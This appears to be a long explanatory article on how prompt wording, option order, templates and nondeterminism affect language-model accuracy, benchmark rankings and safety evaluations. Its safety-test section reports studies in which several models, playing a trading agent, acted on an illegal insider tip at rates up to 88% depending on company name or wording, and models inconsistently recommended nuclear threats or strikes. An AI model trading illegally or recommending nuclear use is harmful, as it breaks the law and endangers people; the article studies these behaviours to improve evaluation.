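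Mirzadeh and colleagues describe GSM1K, a set of questions that other researchers wrote to match GSM8K in style and complexity but did not publish. If a model does worse on GSM1K than on GSM8K, memorisation is the likely reason, provided the two sets are equally difficult. A model that uses shortcuts should do about as well on both, since new questions in the same style usually contain the same regularities. A high score on unpublished questions is therefore good evidence against memorisation but little evidence about whether the model uses shortcuts.

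A suitable control for irrelevant clauses would add a clause of the same length without a number, such as one about the colour of the shelf. If only the clause with a number lowers accuracy, and the wrong answers use that number, the shortcut explains the errors better than the extra length does.

The evidence that training frequencies cause errors is stronger for ciphers and reversed facts than for changed numbers in school problems. For reversed facts, Berglund and colleagues invented the facts, so the models could not have met the test items before fine-tuning. The large gap between directions also appeared when both answers were names the model had just learned, so ordinary difficulty is an unlikely cause. For ciphers, McCoy and colleagues predicted particular wrong answers and compared tasks that need the same steps.

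A model may remember some test questions, solve others with a shortcut and make ordinary mistakes on the rest, so researchers can't tell from its average score alone how much each contributes.

### When using frequency is reasonable

A model that is unsure of an answer should take frequency into account. In the invented cipher example, "come" is the right answer 69% of the time if the two probabilities are accurate and the messages resemble ordinary text, so choosing "code" would cause more errors. People also rely on frequency when they read a smudged word or listen to speech in a noisy room.

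Many tests remove this advantage by making improbable answers as common as probable ones. These tests show what a model relies on, but not how often it makes mistakes in ordinary use. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that replacing an unlikely word with a likely one is sometimes what the user wants, for example when the unlikely word is a typing error. They also stress that they are claiming some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that models can't do them.

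This defence is limited because a cipher text determines its answer exactly, so the model is uncertain because it hasn't learned the cipher well enough. Using frequency compensates well for that weakness, but better training could remove it. The improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview on rare tasks suggests that much of it can be removed, as does GPT-4o's negligible drop on GSM-Symbolic. The improvement was uneven, though, since o1-preview still decoded more accurately when the answer was probable.

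The defence doesn't work for the reversal curse. Writers who state a fact one way often state it the other way too, so after training on "A is B", a good predictor should raise the probability of "B is A". The fine-tuned GPT-3 models showed no measurable increase. Their error came from generalising too little, not from relying too much on frequent patterns.

How much the reliance on frequency matters depends on the task. If someone asks for a readable version of a badly scanned letter, a model that replaces an improbable word with a probable one will usually be right. If a lawyer needs an exact copy of a contract, replacing an unusual term with a more common one is an error, and it is hard to notice because the result reads more naturally than the original.

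## What post-training and written-out reasoning change

In many of the experiments so far, the network had to produce its answer in a single pass. A reasoning model first writes intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Later tokens can attend to these steps, so the model can restate the prompt in a form that is easier to use before it answers.

### How written steps get round a cause

When a prompt contains "strawberry", the model receives the tokens "Straw" and "berry" rather than individual letters. If it writes the word out letter by letter, each letter becomes a token that it can count in later steps. The model still has to recall the spelling from its weights, but this is rarely a problem for common words, since even GPT-4 spelled nearly all single-token words correctly. Zhang and colleagues' objection that the steps start from incomplete information therefore applies mainly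 to tokens whose spelling the model hasn't learned.

*The First Impression Problem* (2025) compared direct answers with answers after reasoning on a Chinese character-counting test:

| Model | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8% | 99.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 92.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 17.3% | 73.3% |

The direct answers were majority votes, so random sampling probably explains little of the gap. But developers trained all three models to reason before answering, and having to answer immediately may have hurt them for that reason alone.

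Copying helps when the evidence is far from the question. It moves a fact from 30,000 tokens away to a few dozen, and the copy's vectors can also include information from the question. Du and colleagues go further by having the model recite the evidence and then starting a new prompt without the irrelevant text. An ordinary chain of thought leaves that text in the input, where it still competes for attention.

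*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that the position of the relevant text affected reasoning much less when the model had retrieved that text correctly. When retrieval failed, accuracy dropped sharply if the text was in the middle. This fits the idea that copying helps, although the questions where retrieval succeeded may also be easier.

A model can also restate premises in the order a proof needs them, provided it picks the right one at each step. Written steps do less to reduce a model's preference for common answers, because the weights that cause the preference also produce the steps. For example, o1-preview still decoded probable sentences far more accurately than improbable ones.

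### What intermediate steps add in theory

Some computations probably don't fit into one pass. Suppose a text describes five different cups in a row and then lists hundreds of moves that rearrange them. A person would update the arrangement after each move. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't use a new layer for each move when the list has more moves than the model has layers.

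*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) treats this problem mathematically. In one pass, a transformer can compute only functions in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve with gates that can take majority votes. Researchers widely believe that tracking rearrangements of five objects is outside this class, though nobody has proved it. If the model writes down the arrangement after every move, it can compute each new arrangement from just the last one and the next move.

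Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved a general result. Let n be the length of the input, t(n) the number of intermediate tokens, and CoT(t(n)) the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many. Then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. SPACE(s) is the set it can solve with about s cells of memory. A second upper limit on CoT(t(n)) is that a Turing machine can solve every problem in it in about t(n)² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

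| Intermediate tokens | Example for n = 1,000 | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | about 10 | Only problems that need very little memory (about log n) |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | At least every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve |
| Polynomial in n | 1,000,000 (n²) | Exactly the problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

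The five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so they belong in the third row. Merrill and Sabharwal don't know of any concrete problem where a logarithmic number of steps helps.

In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine and writes one token per step. To find what a memory cell contains, it has to look up the right earlier token by number. This is difficult because averaging attention gives a count only as a fraction of the position, so a count of 3 appears as 3/10 at position 10 and as 3/40 at position 40. The transformer therefore forms the vectors (3/10, 1/10, −3/10, −1/10) and (3/40, 1/40, −3/40, −1/40), and layer normalisation rescales them to length 1. Both are multiples of (3, 1, −3, −1), so they become identical, and attention can match them.

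The first half of the result, which says what transformers can do, has several conditions:

- Each attention head divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens and gives the others exactly zero.
- Each position attends to earlier positions but not to itself.
- A layer can normalise a chosen part of a vector instead of the whole.
- The precision of the numbers grows with the logarithm of the total length, including the intermediate tokens.

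The upper limits hold without the first three conditions, but they depend on precision. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results, reports that softmax transformers with fixed precision and a logarithmic number of steps can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class that doesn't include parity.

The first condition assumes there is no dilution, so the theorem doesn't show that a real model can still find the right token after thousands of steps. It also doesn't show that training will find suitable weights, only that they exist. Handling reordered options usually doesn't require more computing power, since a model with tree attention gives the same answer for every order in one pass. The theorem is therefore a good explanation for gains on long chains of dependent steps, but not for gains in robustness to order or format.

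### Reordered options and moved documents

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct MMLU answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D. The table shows the gap between the best and worst accuracy, in percentage points, for models answering directly and after the instruction "Let's think step by step":

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
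|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Reasoning narrowed the gap in six of the eight models, but the benefit was less reliable in other languages. Even with the step-by-step instruction, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had one of 29.5 points in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed within 3.4 points in all five languages.

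In the multi-document test, Li and colleagues gave the models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and moved that document to five different positions. Without extended reasoning, the accuracy gap between positions in English ranged from 2.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 to 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most models still did best when the document was at the beginning or end. Accuracy became more even across positions when DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 ran in thinking mode, in which the model writes long reasoning before its answer. Li and colleagues describe thinking models as "nearly immune to position bias".

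That conclusion is stronger than the document test supports, because there was little bias left to remove. With 500 questions per score and accuracy of about 80%, each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the best and worst of five independent scores would differ by about 4 points by chance. The noise is smaller here because every position used the same questions, but a 2-point gap is still very small. The other 19 documents were also chosen at random from the same dataset, so most were probably easy to dismiss.

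Li and colleagues examined 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly at more positions with thinking than without. They attribute 38.4% of the improvements to better handling of conflicting documents and 27.7% to better identification of the relevant document, and leave the rest unexplained. This analysis measures accuracy more than sensitivity to position, because a question that went from wrong at all five positions to right at all five counts as an improvement even though position made no difference either time.

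A model's answers can also be unstable even when its accuracy is similar across positions. In Hanna and Feng's tests, reasoning almost evened out Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy across positions but left over half of its answers unstable. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU fell by 7.2 points, to about 13%, and its accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Qwen2.5-7B's flip rate rose by 2.5 points, possibly by chance.

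Reasoning may help least when there is no correct answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four models with 8 to 9 billion weights on economic choices, with and without explaining their reasoning first. With reasoning, the estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 and also increased in Ministral 3 and Gemma 2. In Qwen3 it reversed and became stronger, going from 0.31 to −1.14. The study suggests that the written reasons may justify a biased choice instead of correcting it. The choices also became more deterministic overall, which could make an unchanged preference look larger.

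### Longer reasoning

More reasoning gives a model more chances to find the evidence and correct a mistake. It also puts more text between the prompt and the answer, and an early error becomes input for every later step. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models generally rises as more of the reasoning becomes available. But when stronger models continued from incorrect reasoning, they sometimes corrected it and sometimes stuck to it.

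Xu and colleagues tested how rubric order affects GPT-OSS-20B as a judge of stories. They measured its bias with a χ² statistic, which is zero if the judge uses every position in the rubric equally often. The statistic was 151 at low reasoning effort, 43 at medium and 58 at high. A small rise in one model is weak evidence that bias returns with longer reasoning, but it does suggest that more reasoning can stop reducing bias.

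*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found a similar result for cognitive biases, a broader group than position bias. It compared the size of the bias with the number of reasoning tokens the models actually wrote. The bias didn't reliably shrink in any model as it wrote more tokens, including DeepSeek-R1, which wrote about 700 to 2,800, and Qwen3, which wrote about 500 to 3,400.

For long inputs, the necessary data are mostly missing. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) found no reasoning benchmark that controlled task position, surrounding text and total length together. The developers' own results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and two other recent models had the same gap.

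Self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and takes a majority vote, doesn't solve the problem either. Byerly and Khashabi (2026) found that it lowered performance on long inputs and amplified errors due to position. The evidence is in the same place in the input for every sample, so the samples tend to contain the same mistake. If each of nine independent samples gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 73% of the time. Voting across different orders of the input is more useful because it varies the cause of the error.

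### Dependence on a chat template

Post-training trains a model on questions in many layouts, but usually wraps them all in one chat template, a fixed arrangement of text and special markers that separates the user's message from the reply. Commercial services add the template automatically, while people who run open models may have to add it themselves. In Zheng and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, replies stayed mostly garbled without such markers.

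A template can also hurt a model that hasn't learned to use it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models on MATH500 with different prompts:

| Prompt | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen template | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| Four solved examples | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| Question alone | 61.8% | 69.0% |

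The R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks and then answers inside tags. The Qwen template contains instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The templates therefore differ in their instructions as well as their layout. The model may also have scored zero because the scoring program couldn't find its answers, rather than because the model had lost its mathematical ability.

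Qwen2.5 base models answered every question even without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers trained them on questions and answers joined together without one. Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often with a suitable template, because without one they tended to continue the question as if it were ordinary text. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that templates also significantly changed the scores of Qwen2.5-32B-Base, so the effect isn't limited to small or specialised models.

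### Format gains that look like reasoning gains

Developers often improve reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. If training starts with an unsuitable template, the model can earn more reward just by adapting to it. Suppose a base model scores 51% with the template and 69% without, and training raises its score with the template to 72%. The reported gain is 21 points, but the trained model scores only 3 points higher than the base model did without the template.

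Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found this pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Even random rewards and rewards for wrong answers raised its MATH-500 score, but much of the apparent gain only brought the model up to the score it had before this training when prompted without a template. The same rewards did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score or lowered it. The post-trained version of the Qwen model, already trained on the template, gained little.

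*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only for using the right format. This raised its MATH500 score by about 29% and its average over several tests by about 11%. If the first figure is in percentage points, it nearly matches the 28.8-point gap between the Qwen template and the question alone in the table above. Rewarding correct answers could add more. On some tests, accuracy also kept rising after most answers were in the required box, which suggests that reasoning improved too.

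Memorisation is another source of false gains. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, both rates were zero. The researchers therefore generated random arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. Correct rewards raised accuracy on these beyond what the base model could reach, while random rewards brought no reliable gain and inverted rewards lowered accuracy. If the MATH-500 gains came only from adapting to the format, random rewards should probably have helped here too, so memorisation must account for a good part of those gains.

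### Removed causes and compensated causes

Reinforcement learning and other post-training change the weights, and written-out reasoning steps change the input. Neither changes the tokeniser, the causal mask or the attention formula, so they compensate for the causes of sensitivity without removing them. By contrast, tree attention removes the effect of option order, and a byte-level model does not hide letters inside multi-character tokens.

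An error that written-out reasoning compensates for can return when the model answers without reasoning, as in DeepSeek-R1's direct answers on the character-counting test. Compensating also takes extra tokens. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 736 tokens of reasoning on the half of the questions where its direct guess deviated more, compared with 557 on the other half.

Compensation can also fail while the model is reasoning. The model may misspell a rarely trained token, leave out a necessary passage when it copies the evidence, or run out of tokens before answering. A decision model can't compensate in this way because it writes no text. Its developers have to change the network or its training, or run the model on several versions of the input.

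## What the sensitivity does to tests of models

The sensitivity that remains after training also affects the benchmark scores people use to compare models. A score usually comes from one template, and another template with the same meaning would often have given a different score. The published score is therefore one sample from the distribution of scores that equivalent templates would produce.

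### Two models that swap places

In this invented example, two models answer the same questions under six equivalent templates:

| Template | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 71% | 64% | 69% | 58% | 67% | 61% | 65% |
| Model B | 66% | 68% | 65% | 67% | 63% | 67% | 66% |

An evaluator who uses only template 1 will report that A is 5 points better, while one who uses only template 2 will report that B is 4 points better. The FormatSpread tests found reversals like this in real models. Adding questions that use the same template doesn't help. It narrows the usual margin of error, which makes a conclusion that depends on the template look more certain.

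To compare the models, the evaluator can subtract A's score from B's under each template, which gives −5, 4, −4, 9, −4 and 6. The mean is 1 point and the standard deviation is 6.1, so the standard error is 6.1/√6, or 2.5. With six templates, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors to either side of the mean, from −5.4 to 7.4 points. The data therefore don't show which model is better on average. This interval treats the six templates as a random sample of those people might use, and it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

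### Scores over many prompts

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that the right summary depends on who needs it. A company that builds a model into a product can choose the template, so it should compare the models' best scores, and A wins by 71% to 68%. The average is more useful to a developer who can't control how people phrase their requests. A third measure combines the two:

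best × (1 − (best − average))

This gives 0.667 for A and 0.666 for B, a near tie that hides the difference the company cares about. The best score also tends to be partly luck, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the chosen template on new questions.

The researchers tested 16 open models on 25 tasks, with about 175 to 240 paraphrased instructions per task, and ran smaller tests on other tasks and on OpenAI models. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one instruction and ninth with another. This is an extreme case, because they picked that pair of instructions from thousands of possible pairs. Kendall's W, which measures how well the rankings from all the instructions agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical), is more representative. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple word tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder tasks. The models are old, and strict matching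 of answers on the harder tasks may have added to the disagreement.

Running every template on every question is expensive. For 100 templates and the roughly 14,000 questions of MMLU, it takes 1.4 million runs per model. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, instead run a small sample of template–question pairs, spread evenly over both, and fit the formula

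P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

where θᵢ measures how well template i works and βⱼ how difficult question j is. If θᵢ is 1 and βⱼ is 0.2, the model should answer correctly 69% of the time. Such predictions fill in the pairs that nobody ran. On MMLU, this gave accurate estimates of the score distribution for about the cost of two ordinary evaluations, although the best and worst scores were harder to estimate than the median. The formula assumes that a good template helps on every question, so it is unsuitable for predicting which individual answers will change.

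Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates. Most models' accuracy varied by around 10 points within a subject, but by much less when averaged over all 57 subjects. Independent changes in individual answers could produce much of this pattern. Suppose 20% of the answers are unstable and each is right half the time. The best and worst of 100 templates would then typically differ by about 7 points on a subject with 250 questions, but by only about 1 point on all 14,000 questions.

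### Newer models and current practice

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and open Llama and Qwen models on eight benchmarks with typing errors, extra spaces, paraphrases and other changes. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful change to the spelling or spacing of words lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude and 9.3 for GPT-5. Paraphrases lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so these losses may overstate its sensitivity in normal use. A single kind of change altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases.

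They also split the variance of the results into parts due to the questions and to the prompts. The prompt part is the average of p(1 − p) over all questions, where p is the share of prompt versions in which the model answers a question correctly. Suppose a model always gets six of ten questions right, always gets two wrong, and gets the other two right half the time. The total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the prompt part is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 24% of the total.

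In the real tests, the prompt part reached about half of the total variance for some models. The share can be this large even when a model is stable on nearly every question. A model that always gets 96% of questions right and gets the other 4% right half the time has a total variance of 0.0196 and a prompt part of 0.01, which is 51%. The share should therefore appear next to the accuracy and the flip rate.

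Choosing prompts separately for each model can produce almost any ranking. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six small embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search, with about 40 prompts per task. It reports that the choice of prompts could put any of them first, including those that ranked last by default.

Researchers have proposed many ways to evaluate models over several prompts. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), for example, takes each question's success rate across different wordings and studies how these rates are distributed. But Romanou and colleagues say the standard is still a single accuracy figure from a fixed prompt.

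### How many orders an audit needs

An audit of option order can't try every order when a question has many options, since twelve options have 479 million orders. *Maya a1* measured how much a short audit misses on Laya, the small decision model from which its researchers trained Maya. They called a question unstable if its answer changed at least once across all the orders they tried.

| Options | Orders in the full set | Unstable questions found with two orders | With four orders |
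|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 77% | not reported |
| 5 | 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 12 | 6 | 48% | 82% |

The last row is too optimistic, because testing six orders also misses some unstable questions. When the researchers tried 24 orders, the share of twelve-option questions found to be unstable rose from 26.7% to 35.2%. Two orders would find only about 36% of that larger group.

The number of orders needed depends on how rare the second answer is. If a question gets one answer in a share q of all orders and another in the rest, n random orders will miss the change with probability

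qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.9, two orders find the change only 18% of the time. Finding it 95% of the time takes 29 orders.

Two random orders per question are enough to estimate the average pairwise flip rate if there are many questions. The model's confidence can help identify individual unstable questions. When questions were ranked by Laya's confidence, it changed its answer on 54% of those in the lowest third and 8% of those in the highest third.

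### Noise at temperature zero

Commercial services can return different answers to identical requests even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced this to the way servers group requests.

Computers round a network's numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time. But 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010, because 1008 rounds up.

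Thinking Machines trace the varying answers to the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Its size depends on how many other people are using the service, and it can change how the software divides up a sum. This slightly changes the scores for the next token. If two tokens are nearly tied, the model may choose the other one, and everything it writes afterwards can be different. For ordinary text generation, Thinking Machines reject the common explanation that parallel processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same processor gives exactly the same result.

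*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors also affect a model's output. The effect is largest in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. Software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size avoids the batch effect but runs more slowly.

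Evaluators therefore need to repeat runs with the order fixed, even at temperature zero. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 90% of runs with one wording and 30% with another. Over both wordings it is right 60% of the time, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance within each wording averages (0.09 + 0.21)/2 = 0.15, which is noise. Only the remaining 0.09 comes from the wording. Running each wording once would not separate the noise from the effect of the wording. Romanou and colleagues used single runs, so they treat their figure for the prompt's effect as an upper limit.

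*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that one judge model's agreement with the correct labels varied by at most 0.6 points across three temperatures, and treats this as an upper limit on run-to-run variation. But, as with reordered options, a steady average can hide changes in individual verdicts. Agreement fell by 4.8 to 6.5 points when a one-sentence instruction replaced a detailed rubric. The rubric gave the judge more information about how to score, so this drop is not purely a formatting effect.

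### Safety tests

Many safety tests measure how often a model chooses a harmful action. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the effect of prompt format on these tests as a concern to investigate, because most of the evidence about format effects comes from tests of ability.

One direct test is *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, by Aithos, a foundation that studies how AI systems make decisions. It uses a scenario that Scheurer and colleagues published to study deception, in which the model plays a trading agent at a company in financial trouble and receives an illegal tip about a share. Aithos wrote 36 versions of the scenario with different names, punctuation or wording, and ran each 300 times on seven models at a temperature of 0.7.

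GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 never traded on the tip. DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B often did, and three of these four went from 0% in some versions to between 70% and 88% in others. For Llama, changing only the name of the company gave these rates:

| Company | Runs with insider trading |
|---|---|
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
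| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% |
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |

Random sampling can't explain a 45-point gap, because with 300 runs, each rate has a standard error of at most 2.9 points. The results for the three models that always refused don't show how sensitive those models are when they are less certain, since a rate of zero can't fall and may be far from the point where wording matters. Aithos also doesn't take their refusals as proof of general robustness.

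The four models that broke the law did so more often in the published version than on average across the versions. Aithos suggests that the published version may contain subtle cues, or that the models may have learned the behaviour from text about the earlier study. Either way, a test that used only the published version would have overestimated their average rate.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on what a state should do in a nuclear crisis. They ran each prompt five times. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of these prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. The researchers shuffled the options before every run and used a temperature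 of 1, so these figures reflect both order sensitivity and random sampling.

The repeated runs also show that an average rate can hide inconsistent answers to the same prompt. DeepSeek chose a nuclear option in about a fifth of its answers, but 78% of those nuclear choices came from prompts where it chose a non-nuclear option in another run.

### Unstable disposition or different situation?

If rewording a scenario changes how often a model breaks the law, the model may have no stable disposition to measure. Or the new wording may describe a different situation, in which a different choice is reasonable.

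The company names support the first explanation. "Phoenix" gives an agent no better reason to trade illegally, even if it suggests a company recovering from disaster. The full rewrites are harder to interpret. One increases the loss on the share from 7% to 8%, sets the announcement for "tomorrow", and changes the prediction that the share "will skyrocket" to "should jump significantly". A human trader might also respond to a nearer deadline or a less certain profit, so spreads that include these rewrites may overstate the effect of wording alone.

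Some changes to a prompt are meant to create a different situation. In the nuclear scenarios, the models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because the two states have different military positions and the better advice may differ too.

Evaluators could distinguish between the explanations by changing one detail at a time and having people judge, without seeing the results, whether it should affect the decision. If people consider a detail irrelevant and the model's choices still change by more than they do in repeated runs, the disposition is unstable. If people consider it relevant, evaluators should report the scenarios separately. For safety, they should also report the rate for the worst version, because a user's ordinary wording may lead to the harmful action even when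 the average rate is low. They should estimate that rate from new runs, because the highest of 36 measured rates is probably inflated by chance.

### What a test report should state

*EvalSafetyGap* recommends publishing the exact template, the sampling settings, the rule for ordering items, the number of prompt variants and the method of combining their results. Jensen and colleagues add agreement across repeated runs, refusals and failed answers. With the problems above in mind, a report should state:

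- the model version, the full prompt and the sampling settings, along with the hardware and software if the evaluator ran the model
- how the evaluator chose the variants and option orders, and who checked that they had the same meaning
- how many times each variant ran, and how often answers changed between identical runs
- the average and range over variants, with the flip rate or worst-case accuracy and its exact definition
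- how the evaluator scored the answers, and how many were refusals or unreadable
- whether the margin of error covers the choice of questions, the choice of prompts, random variation between runs, or some combination of these.

For model A in the first example, the report would give an average accuracy of 65% over six templates, with a range of 58% to 71%. If the testers ran each template only once, they would add that the range includes an unknown amount of run-to-run noise.
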